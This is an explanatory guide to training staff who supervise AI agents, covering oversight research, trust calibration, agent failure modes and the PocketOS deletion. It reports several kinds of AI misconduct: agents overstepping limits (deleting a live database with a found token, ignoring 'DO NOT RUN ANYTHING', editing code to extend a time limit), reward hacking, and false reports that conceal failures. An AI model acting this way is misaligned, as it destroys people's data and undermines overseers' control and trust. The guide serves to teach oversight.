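# Training staff to supervise AI agents: when to intervene, and how trust is built or lost

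## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system that turns a goal into a plan and carries out the plan with software tools. It is built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When asked about a late parcel, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent with the right connections can look up the parcel, order a replacement and write to the customer. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* lists three parts of an agent: a model that interprets instructions and picks the next step, tools for gathering information or acting, and guardrails, which are limits people set on the agent.

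Organisations that hand work to agents give some of their staff a new duty, which researchers call human oversight. A supervisor is anyone on staff responsible for watching, correcting or stopping an agent, whatever their job title, such as a clerk who reads an agent's draft letters before they go out. An intervention is any act that changes what an agent does or what happens to its output, such as deleting a paragraph from a draft letter, pausing the agent or taking over its work.

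Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation has to assign people to it and train them, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They add that the most demanding form of oversight also has to limit the risks that human interventions create.

Research on this kind of work began decades before AI agents existed. It first covered process plants and cockpits, and later cars and medical aids. Studies of people overseeing language-model agents are recent and small. A finding about an autopilot may not hold for an agent, so it matters which kind of system each finding comes from.

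### From goal to plan to action

Suppose an online shop's customer-service team has an agent that issues refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* sorts an agent's tools into those that fetch data, those that take action, and other agents it can call on, such as a refund agent. The shop's agent can read the order database and refund policy, and it can act by paying money back, sending emails and passing tickets to a colleague. According to Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, a trade-press account of the guide, OpenAI treats human intervention as a critical safeguard for high-risk actions and for cases where an agent keeps failing. The shop therefore lets the agent pay refunds of up to £100 on its own, while larger refunds wait for a member of the team.

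A customer writes that the kettle in her order arrived cracked and she wants a refund. The agent then works roughly as follows.

1. The goal comes from the team's standing instruction (settle refund requests according to the policy) together with the customer's message.
2. The language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps: find the order, check the date, look up the rule for damaged goods, work out the amount, pay, write to the customer.
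3. Software connected to the model carries out the steps with the tools. Each result feeds back, and the plan can change on the way. If the order number is missing, the agent may search by name.
4. The run leaves an output (the payment and the email) and a trace, the record of what the agent did.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does. Errors can occur when the agent turns the goal into a plan or when it carries out the plan. For example, a customer may ask for "my money back" on a kettle, and the model may plan to refund the whole order. Even if the plan is right, the payment tool may time out and the agent may try again, refunding the customer twice.

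They trace the gap to what people delegate. Someone who fastens a seatbelt delegates an action, while someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow. Suppose the kettle was half of a two-for-one offer and the policy doesn't cover such offers. The agent will choose an amount, and nobody on the team may notice that there was a decision to make.

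### Before, during and after the run

Passi and Singh call the supervision that happens before a run "steering." Supervisors set which files and services the agent may reach, how much it may spend, and which actions need approval. They also give the agent guidance, such as telling the refund agent that each item in a two-for-one offer counts at half the price. It is hard to decide how much to spell out, because an agent with sparse instructions may misread the goal, while writing exhaustive ones puts the work back on the person. Scientists in the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork argued over "minimal" and "maximal" prompts. In one small experiment there, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run.

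Practitioners put real effort into this stage. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use agents at work. Besides monitoring the agent and reviewing its work later, the developers set controls before writing a prompt and worked out plans with the agent. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all used agents regularly, so the interviews are weak evidence of what a customer-service team does. The researchers expect the difficulties to be worse for people with less experience.

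During the run, a supervisor can watch the plan and the log, approve intermediate steps or stop the agent. Which errors she can catch depends on the level of detail she reviews. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command. For example, she might approve "refund the kettle, £35" and the agent might then enter 350. If the agent asks only after an irreversible action, the survey calls this notification rather than control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, and software that holds a doubtful action while steps that don't depend on it continue. In the shop, a £140 refund would wait for approval while the agent continued with the rest of the queue.

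An agent works too fast for anyone to read everything it does live, so a good monitor looks for a few signs that reveal errors. Ryo, the lead researcher on the laboratory's project, had one for an analysis of how fruit flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their plotted traces should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis is wrong. A refund team could compare the total repaid on each order with the price the customer paid to spot double payments quickly.

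Auditing, the review of outputs and records, happens after the run. The records can be very long. Passi and Singh cite Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words.

Checking only an agent's output is quicker than also reviewing its procedure, but it can mislead badly. The laboratory asked an agent to compare the speed of a group of flies with a light on and with it off. The agent returned a file whose values fell within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first counted it a success. When they reviewed the procedure, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. This is a silent defect, an error that gives no outward sign and passes the routine checks.

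### Four conditions, and why a pause button is not enough

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight.

- **Knowledge:** the supervisor understands what the agent can do, what its limits are and how it tends to fail. She needs a realistic mental model, a working picture of what a system does, how it works and where it goes wrong. A cook who knows that the oven runs hot at the back has a mental model of the oven.
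- **Observation:** she can see and make sense of what the agent is doing, including intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the final result.
- **Control:** she can direct the agent's work, for example by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions.
- **Intervention:** she can step in while it still helps, to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down.

Intervention depends on the other three. Suppose the refund agent starts repaying the full price of kettles bought in the two-for-one offer, and the supervisor has a pause button and full authority to press it. If her screen shows only "refund completed, £40", she cannot tell which offer applied, so she has no reason to pause the agent. If she has the complete log but doesn't know that the agent improvises when the policy doesn't cover a case, she will probably scroll past the line that matters, because the payment went through without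 an error. She could pause the agent occasionally on suspicion, but this would also delay correct refunds, and she would still have to work out which earlier ones were wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that even well-timed kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions.

In the products Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly offered intervention, sometimes control, and much less of the other two. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

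Passi and Singh drew their four conditions from fieldwork and earlier literature, but did not measure how many more errors a supervisor catches when all four hold. Their framework may also be incomplete. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists epistemic access (roughly, knowledge and observation together), causal power (control), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two concern the person and have no direct counterpart in Passi and Singh's framework. For example, a supervisor whose bonus depends on tickets closed per hour may have all the necessary information and controls, and still approve refunds without checking them properly.

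### What older automation taught

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants with examples from flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One such task is monitoring. The company installs a controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable, and he has no sound basis for doing so if the company brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough.

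She also pointed out that even motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who must suddenly take over has no time to do this. Skills fade without use. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

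Only part of this applies to the refund team. Nobody can follow hundreds of refunds an hour step by step. But a shop may well have bought its agent for speed or cost, in which case staff who have handled refunds for years can judge for themselves whether a refund is wrong.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two opposite failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse, commonly after false alarms. A team member who approves every refund above £100 without reading it is misusing the agent. A colleague who works out every refund by hand after seeing too many needless warnings is an example of disuse. They also describe abuse, in which managers automate a function without considering the effect on human performance, and the operator's role becomes a by-product. Training that only tells staff to be more careful may reduce misuse but make disuse worse.

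Several narrower terms describe how overreliance shows itself.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Checking a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant | A household never tests its smoke alarm because it has always worked |
| Automation bias | Giving an automated output more weight than the available evidence supports | A driver believes the satnav over a "road closed" sign |
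| Omission error | Failing to act on a problem because the system did not flag it | A writer leaves "form" for "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it |
| Commission error | Following a system's output although it is wrong | The same writer accepts the spell-checker's "correction" of a surname |

An intervention criterion is a stated rule for what evidence and what stakes call for intervention. It helps guard against both misuse and disuse. Parents use such a rule when they agree to call the doctor if a child's fever passes a certain temperature.

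### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Trust is the attitude that a system will do what one needs when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on older automation and on trust between people, describes a chain in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all make reliance differ from trust. A traveller may follow a phone map she distrusts because she has no other, and a pharmacist may trust a tablet-counting machine but still count by hand because the rules require it. Surveying the refund team about their trust in the agent will therefore not show how often they check its work.

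Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. For example, someone with calibrated trust in weather forecasts plans around tomorrow's forecast and ignores the one for two weeks ahead. Lee and See call trust above the system's real capability overtrust, and trust below it distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

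A single overall level of trust is also too crude to guide supervision. Lee and See distinguish between how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability (resolution) and whether it attaches to particular functions (specificity). A refund supervisor with specific trust would approve refunds for damaged goods quickly and check those involving special offers more carefully.

### How agents differ from the machines in most studies

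Bainbridge's operator could compare a reading with a target value, but a refund supervisor has no such value for the fair settlement of an unusual complaint. Builders make agents flexible on purpose, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that nobody can therefore list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but the agent that measured one fly did not fail obviously.

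Unlike an autopilot, the refund agent can also write a fluent explanation of its decision, and that explanation may read just as well when the refund is wrong. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own steps can be inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect, and that a coherent explanation may not help the reviewer at all.

Agents also change while people are supervising them. Gaube and her co-authors count shifts in a model's effectiveness over time and shorter development cycles among the new difficulties of oversight. The biology laboratory designs its tasks so that it can rerun them on different versions and track the changes. If a supervisor learns in March that the agent miscalculates special offers, an update may have fixed this by June and introduced new errors that the supervisor doesn't know about.

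Some specialists think the novelty of supervising AI is overstated. In a seminar reported by Langer and colleagues, one working group described the human problems of oversight as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". This is convincing for attention and workload, where the limits are human. It is less convincing for findings about how trust settles over weeks of use, because those findings depend on the machine staying the same throughout.

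## What do supervisors need to understand about how agents behave?

Training can give supervisors knowledge, the first of Passi and Singh's four conditions, but not a clearer screen or a faster pause button. The refund supervisor needs to know how the agent fails, how to recognize those failures in what she sees, and how well its past good work predicts its work today. She doesn't need to know how a language model works internally. She does need to understand refunds, because catching defects has so far been associated with skill in the subject rather than experience with agents.

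Passi and Singh, together with the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, name most of the kinds of failure. Neither source counts how often each kind occurs, so a team has to learn that from its own agent's record.

### Misread goals and unstated assumptions

Agents usually misread a goal because of how the request is worded. People leave out what seems obvious to them, and the model picks a likely interpretation. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes "please cancel the second one", meaning the second kettle in her latest order, and the agent cancels the other order. Every later step may run perfectly. The mistake shows in the plan or the first action, where the order number is wrong. The supervisor will notice it only by comparing that number with the customer's message, because the agent's summary of the message will contain the same misreading.

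One of the biology laboratory's tasks shows how much a short goal can leave out. The agent has to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (the leg is on the ground) or "swing" (it is in the air). These labels only mean something while the fly is walking, but flies also move their legs when grooming, so the analysis needs a second file that marks the walking periods. An agent that ignored this file would return a full set of labels, many of them meaningless.

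An agent makes an unstated assumption when it has the right goal but fills in a missing fact without mentioning it. Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher, gave the example of list numbering, which starts at zero in Python and at one in MATLAB. If an agent moves the fly data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code runs without errors, the plot looks plausible, and the data would still pass Ryo's quick check that the left and right legs alternate.

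An agent handling a shop's refunds may not know which date format the shop uses. If it reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, it can refuse a refund because it thinks the 30 days are up. A single refusal looks like ordinary policy, but the agent repeats the assumption, so its errors tend to go in the same direction. A supervisor can find them by tracing how the agent handles a case whose correct answer she already knows.

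### Shortcuts and broken limits

The agent that measured one fly instead of the group followed the wording of its task but not the intent. It skipped the laboratory's first step, calculating an average for each fly. Passi and Singh quote an assessment of its answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Shortcuts like this are possible whenever a check is easier to satisfy than the task behind it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the score without doing the intended work. It is common enough to distort professional testing. METR, which measures what AI models can do, tests them on timed software tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, for tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the runs initially counted as successes. METR (2026) also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily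 on how METR detected and treated cheating.

When an agent takes a shortcut, it often leaves out something the real work would have produced. The fly analysis, for example, had no separate average for each fly. Suppose the refund team tells its agent to clear all open tickets by five o'clock, and the agent closes them with a polite holding reply. The dashboard shows zero open tickets, but the next morning the same customers write again. A supervisor can look for evidence that the work was done, such as a payment for each closed refund ticket.

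Some agents remove a limit instead of working within it. In 2024, Sakana AI introduced "The AI Scientist", a system meant to automate research. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. An agent acts outside its permitted scope only when something blocks its goal and it has a tool that can remove the obstacle. The warning sign is a log entry showing a file, login or tool that the task doesn't call for.

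### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. The fullest accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee.

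- **Before the incident:** Crane created an access token, a kind of software key, to manage his company's web addresses at Railway. The token in fact gave access to everything in the Railway account, including the power to delete data.
- **Friday 24 April** (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry)**:** The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a key, found Crane's token in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the backups vanished from view along with it. The deletion took nine seconds.
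- **Ten minutes later:** Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive on the social network X.
- **Saturday 25 April:** Customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS went back to a backup that was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.
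- **Sunday 26 April:** In the evening Railway's chief executive restored the data within an hour from internal emergency backups, according to the Greek newspaper report Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026).
- **Monday 27 April:** Crane confirmed the recovery, as Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*.
- **The following days:** Railway changed its system so that customers can undo such a deletion for 48 hours.

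The parties disagree about who was at fault. Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, and pointed out that he had given the agent explicit safety rules. Information Age reported that when some social media users said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Both men have a business to defend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

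Neither side disputes that Crane thought the key did only one job when it could do far more. Someone reading the log live might have noticed the agent searching an unrelated file for a key, but would have had very little time to act. Approval rules for irreversible actions therefore belong in the software. Crane likewise calls written instructions to a model "advisory, not enforcing", and cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

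### False reports and the agent's own explanations

The same model that does an agent's work also writes the report on it, and the report can be false. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "tool hallucination", in which an agent invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong settings or misstates what the tool returned. The paper also cites agents whose reports conceal failures. In the shop, the agent might email a customer that her £35 is on its way when the payment tool has returned an error. The email would look normal, so the supervisor would have to check the payment system, a record the agent doesn't write, to see that there is no payment.

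An agent's explanations after the event have the same weakness. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane called this a written confession and took it as the agent speaking "on the record".

The confession is weaker evidence than he suggests. A language model produces a likely continuation of a conversation, and when an owner asks why his data is gone, an admission of guilt is likely whatever happened earlier. The log would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but no log entry can confirm that the agent "guessed". The agent also wrote that the deletion was irreversible, but Railway restored the data two days later.

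An agent's explanation of an error is still useful for finding the part of the log that a supervisor should read. It isn't independent evidence of what happened, because the system that made the error also wrote the explanation.

### Lost context and failed handovers

A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a long run, early material may drop out or be reduced to a summary. Passi and Singh note that agents lose track of key information and decisions, and miss how one part of a job affects another. For example, a supervisor might tell the refund agent at ticket 5 that kettles from a faulty batch need no photograph, only for it to start asking for photographs again at ticket 80. The usual signs are later steps that contradict earlier ones, or questions that someone has already answered. A supervisor who checks only the first ten tickets of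 the day will miss this, so some checks should come late in the run.

When several agents share a job, one may fail to pass on information or to ask for what it needs. In the shop, one agent might look up the order and see that the kettle was part of a two-for-one offer, but pass on only the list price. The refund agent then refunds that price. Neither agent's log shows an error on its own, so the supervisor has to compare what the first agent found with what the second received.

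Unsafe practices may also spread from one agent to another. Information Age describes a February 2026 preprint by researchers at universities including MIT, Harvard and Stanford, who gave agents access to file systems and email. They reported this spread among other behaviours.

### Why one good run proves little

Agents' abilities are uneven in ways that people find hard to predict. If a new colleague handles a difficult complaint well, her manager can reasonably assume that she will manage the easy ones, but this assumption is less reliable with agents. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update showed that models kept improving at work that software can check automatically, such as coding. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.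 The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A supervisor learns little from a hundred correct refunds about how an agent will reply to a customer whose kettle, a wedding present, arrived in pieces. That reply calls for judgment, whereas a refund with a receipt and a fixed rule is close to the kind of work that software can check.

An agent can produce different results when it attempts the same task twice. Its language model writes text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different plan. The results from its tools also vary. A slow database may return half an order history on Monday and all of it on Tuesday.

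For this reason, the biology laboratory asks separately whether an agent succeeds when people phrase a task in different ways and whether it succeeds repeatedly with the same phrasing. A single success shows only that the agent can sometimes complete the task. Rachel, who supervised the laboratory's project, also worried that a very detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution", so that a success would reflect the scientist's instructions more than the agent's ability.

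The same doubt applies to a sales demonstration, where the presenter has probably practised the wording. An agent that gets only four in five refunds right will still complete a three-refund demonstration without a mistake about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

### Reliability falls as tasks get longer

A long job gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If it has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from, its chance of finishing a job of *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ.

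| Steps in the job | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 22 | 80% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 200 | 13% |

To raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 80%, an organisation has to limit it to jobs about a third as long. For 95%, the limit is five steps. Actual figures will differ because real agents repair some of their mistakes and jobs of equal length vary in difficulty.

METR measures this with tasks it has also given to people. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, is about 12 hours. That is how long the work would take a person, not how long anyone can leave the agent alone. The estimate is very rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model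 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

Succeeding half the time is a poor standard for an agent that pays out money. METR also calculates the length of task that a model completes four times in five, which is shorter. Metavert reports that the two measures have grown at a similar rate, which suggests that newer models have not closed the gap between them. As of October 2026, it listed no time horizon for successors such as Claude Opus 4.7. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), presented a new round of evaluations that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

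These figures probably overstate how well agents do ordinary work. Lee notes that most such tests use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, while real jobs depend on other people and have shifting goals. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He is arguing against forecasts of fast progress, but his conclusion is consistent with Lee's point.

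The refund team can handle long jobs by dividing them into parts and checking the results between parts. If the agent has forty refunds to settle, a supervisor can look at the results after every five. Dividing the job without checking helps little, because an early mistake carries over into the next part.

### How an update can undo what staff have learned

Over a few months, a team learns where its agent makes mistakes and concentrates its checks there. An update that makes the agent better overall can still leave the team worse off if it introduces new mistakes in places the team rarely checks.

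Suppose the old version gets 60 refunds in every 1,000 wrong, and 50 of these involve special offers. The supervisors know this, so they check every special offer and catch all 50, and 10 wrong refunds reach customers. The new version gets only 30 wrong, but 25 of them are scattered among refunds that nobody checks and only 5 involve special offers. The number of wrong refunds that reach customers therefore rises from 10 to 25, even though the agent makes half as many mistakes.

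In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues studied people deciding when to accept an AI system's recommendations. They found that an update that made the system more accurate could make the person and the system perform worse together, if the new errors fell where people had learned to trust the system. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. The result is a good reason to expect the same problem with agents, but it doesn't show how large the problem is, because the system they studied gave single recommendations and did not act by itself.

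Some evidence suggests that improvements to language models also bring new errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a finding by Yin and colleagues that efforts to improve models' reasoning increased tool hallucination. The tools around an agent can also change while the model stays the same. When Railway added its 48-hour delay, the same deletion command went from final to reversible within days. The opposite change would be more dangerous, because staff would still believe they could undo something when they no longer could.

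A team can keep a set of settled refunds and run the agent on them again after each update, in a test copy that pays no money. This will catch large changes but can easily miss small ones. With a set of thirty refunds, an agent that gets one in ten wrong will almost always make at least one mistake, but an agent that gets one in fifty wrong will pass all thirty more than half the time. Supervisors therefore need to check more widely in the first weeks after an update, including the kinds of refund that used to be safe.

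### What to know from memory

The supervisor of the refund agent should be able to state the following from memory, because there is no time to search a manual while the agent is paying out money.

- **Its access:** It reads the order database and the refund policy, pays up to £100 without approval and sends emails. She should have this from whoever set the permissions, and preferably from a test, since Crane was wrong about what his own token could do.
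- **Its usual failures:** It misjudges special offers, misreads dates and sometimes pays twice after the payment tool times out.
- **Their signs:** The total repaid is more than the customer paid, several refusals in a row involve dates that someone could read two ways, or two identical payments appear within minutes of each other.
- **What cannot be undone:** Nobody can take back an email, and money that has reached a customer's account may not come back without her cooperation.
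- **Whom to call:** She knows who can pause the agent, who can cut off its access to the payment system, and who answers at the payment company on a Saturday. Crane reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but only through a public post, and more than a day later he still didn't know whether his data was recoverable.

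## How often do people miss an agent's errors, and why?

A supervisor who knows all of this can still approve a wrong refund. In the most direct test so far, programmers checking a coding agent's work left 43 of 71 silent defects in place, and they were usually confident in the work. In a smaller study, employees of a technology company accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers from an agent that searches the web. Both rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose, so neither predicts how many a refund team would miss. The reasons for the misses are more likely to apply to other teams. Most of the programmers who missed a defect had checked the code, but in ways that couldn't have revealed the problem.

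### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to build six small functions with a coding agent. One function added up the charges and refunds on a member's account. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Before they handed the work over, the code had to pass automatic checks. Participants couldn't see what the checks tested, but they had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

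The researchers controlled the agent's output. In each round of three tasks, one piece of code was correct, one had a silent defect that passed the checks, and one failed the checks and had a comment pointing out the problem. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done, then gave them a second round with three new tasks.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The visible failures have no comparable figure because nobody could finish a task while the checks were failing.

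The 39% average covers a wide spread between tasks. Nine of twelve people fixed the billing function, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only one of twelve fixed the function that merged overlapping class times. One wrong comparison sign made it join a class ending at ten o'clock to another starting at ten. The researchers had not noticed this difference in difficulty when they piloted the tasks. If they had used six tasks as hard as the class-time one, the study would have reported that people miss nearly every error.

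Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for defects they had resolved and 4.12 for those they had missed. After participants saw their results, their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. A manager therefore can't tell whether someone has missed a defect by asking if they are sure.

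A second question, which asked participants how thoroughly they had checked, worked a little better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were informative only when the researchers compared each person's scores with her own other scores. Someone who always gives herself a 5 may check no more thoroughly than a colleague who gives herself a 3, but a drop below her usual score suggests she is more likely to have missed something. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants gave the ratings after the task, when finding a defect could have made them feel they had been thorough.

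People also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so five more minutes of looking would not necessarily have exposed the defect in the other tasks. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they succeeded, compared with 43% on tasks where they failed. They may have been reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. An organisation that measures supervision by clicks or keystrokes could easily reward less effective supervisors.

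### Skill in the work and experience with agents

Participants who called themselves beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact percentages mean little, because participants rated their own skill and only six were beginners and seven advanced, but one would expect more skilled programmers to resolve more defects. The less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident.

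Experience with AI agents showed no such link, as people who often gave agents multi-step jobs caught no more defects than people who seldom did. The study had 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives a shop no reason to choose its most enthusiastic AI user as supervisor over someone who has handled refunds for ten years.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The tasks were mostly one-off judgments, such as classifying an image, rather than work done by agents.

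On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and her co-authors compared experiments using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gain over people alone was 0.64, and the loss against the better of people or AI alone was 0.23.

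The loss came from cases where the AI was better than the person. In those cases, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone, whereas people who were better than the AI improved by 0.46 when they worked with it. One research team described in the meta-analysis ran the same experiment on different material, with an AI of the same accuracy.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
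|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the machine. In the hotel-review task, participants could hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. This adds data to a point Bainbridge made earlier about plant operators. It also suggests that people will have trouble supervising an agent in a field they don't know.

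Results varied enormously between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. The averages also treat every error alike, whereas a shop may accept a few more small mistakes from its staff if they stop one mistaken refund of £10,000. So although the meta-analysis makes it hard to assume that adding a person will improve the result, it doesn't show that supervision is pointless.

### Where the checking failed

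Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did on every silent-defect task, using their messages to the agent, the tests they ran and video from smart glasses. The 43 misses break down as follows.

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
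| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Of the 43 misses, 37 came after extra checking. The general checks in the second row included rerunning the example that came with the task and asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Neither is likely to expose an error the agent has already overlooked. One participant asked the agent to write tests and then ran them, which can work only if the person knows what the tests don't cover.

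A useful check tests for a plausible mistake. The billing function, for example, treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. A test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the code handled cancellations correctly, but a test with an approved charge and a refund of the same size would fail, because the function would return the full charge instead of zero. Both tests take about a minute, but to choose the second, a person has to ask which mistake is plausible and what it would look like.

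The same holds for the shop's refunds. Rereading the agent's email to the customer is a general check, and it will usually miss a wrong refund. Comparing the total repaid with the price paid is a specific check, but it doesn't show whether the agent should have refused the refund. A supervisor who relies on that comparison alone would be like the five participants who tested the wrong risk.

Participants improved in the second round because they ran better checks and read the results better. They checked beyond the minimum about as often as before (91% of tasks, against 92% in the first round). But they produced evidence of the defect on 20 tasks, up from 15, and recognized what it meant on 19, up from 11. Only the gains in recognizing and resolving defects were statistically clear.

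The improvement can't be confidently attributed to the feedback between the rounds, because there was no comparison group that went without it. By the second round, participants had also practiced with the interface and grown suspicious. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Staff who learn that someone is planting errors will look for them, but it isn't clear how long that lasts once they are back at work.

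### What a visible failure does to the next check

Overall, a visible failure did not seem to make participants more alert to silent defects. They resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

The timing seemed to matter, though. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came straight after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between the two. A single success by the agent may have been enough to put people at ease again.

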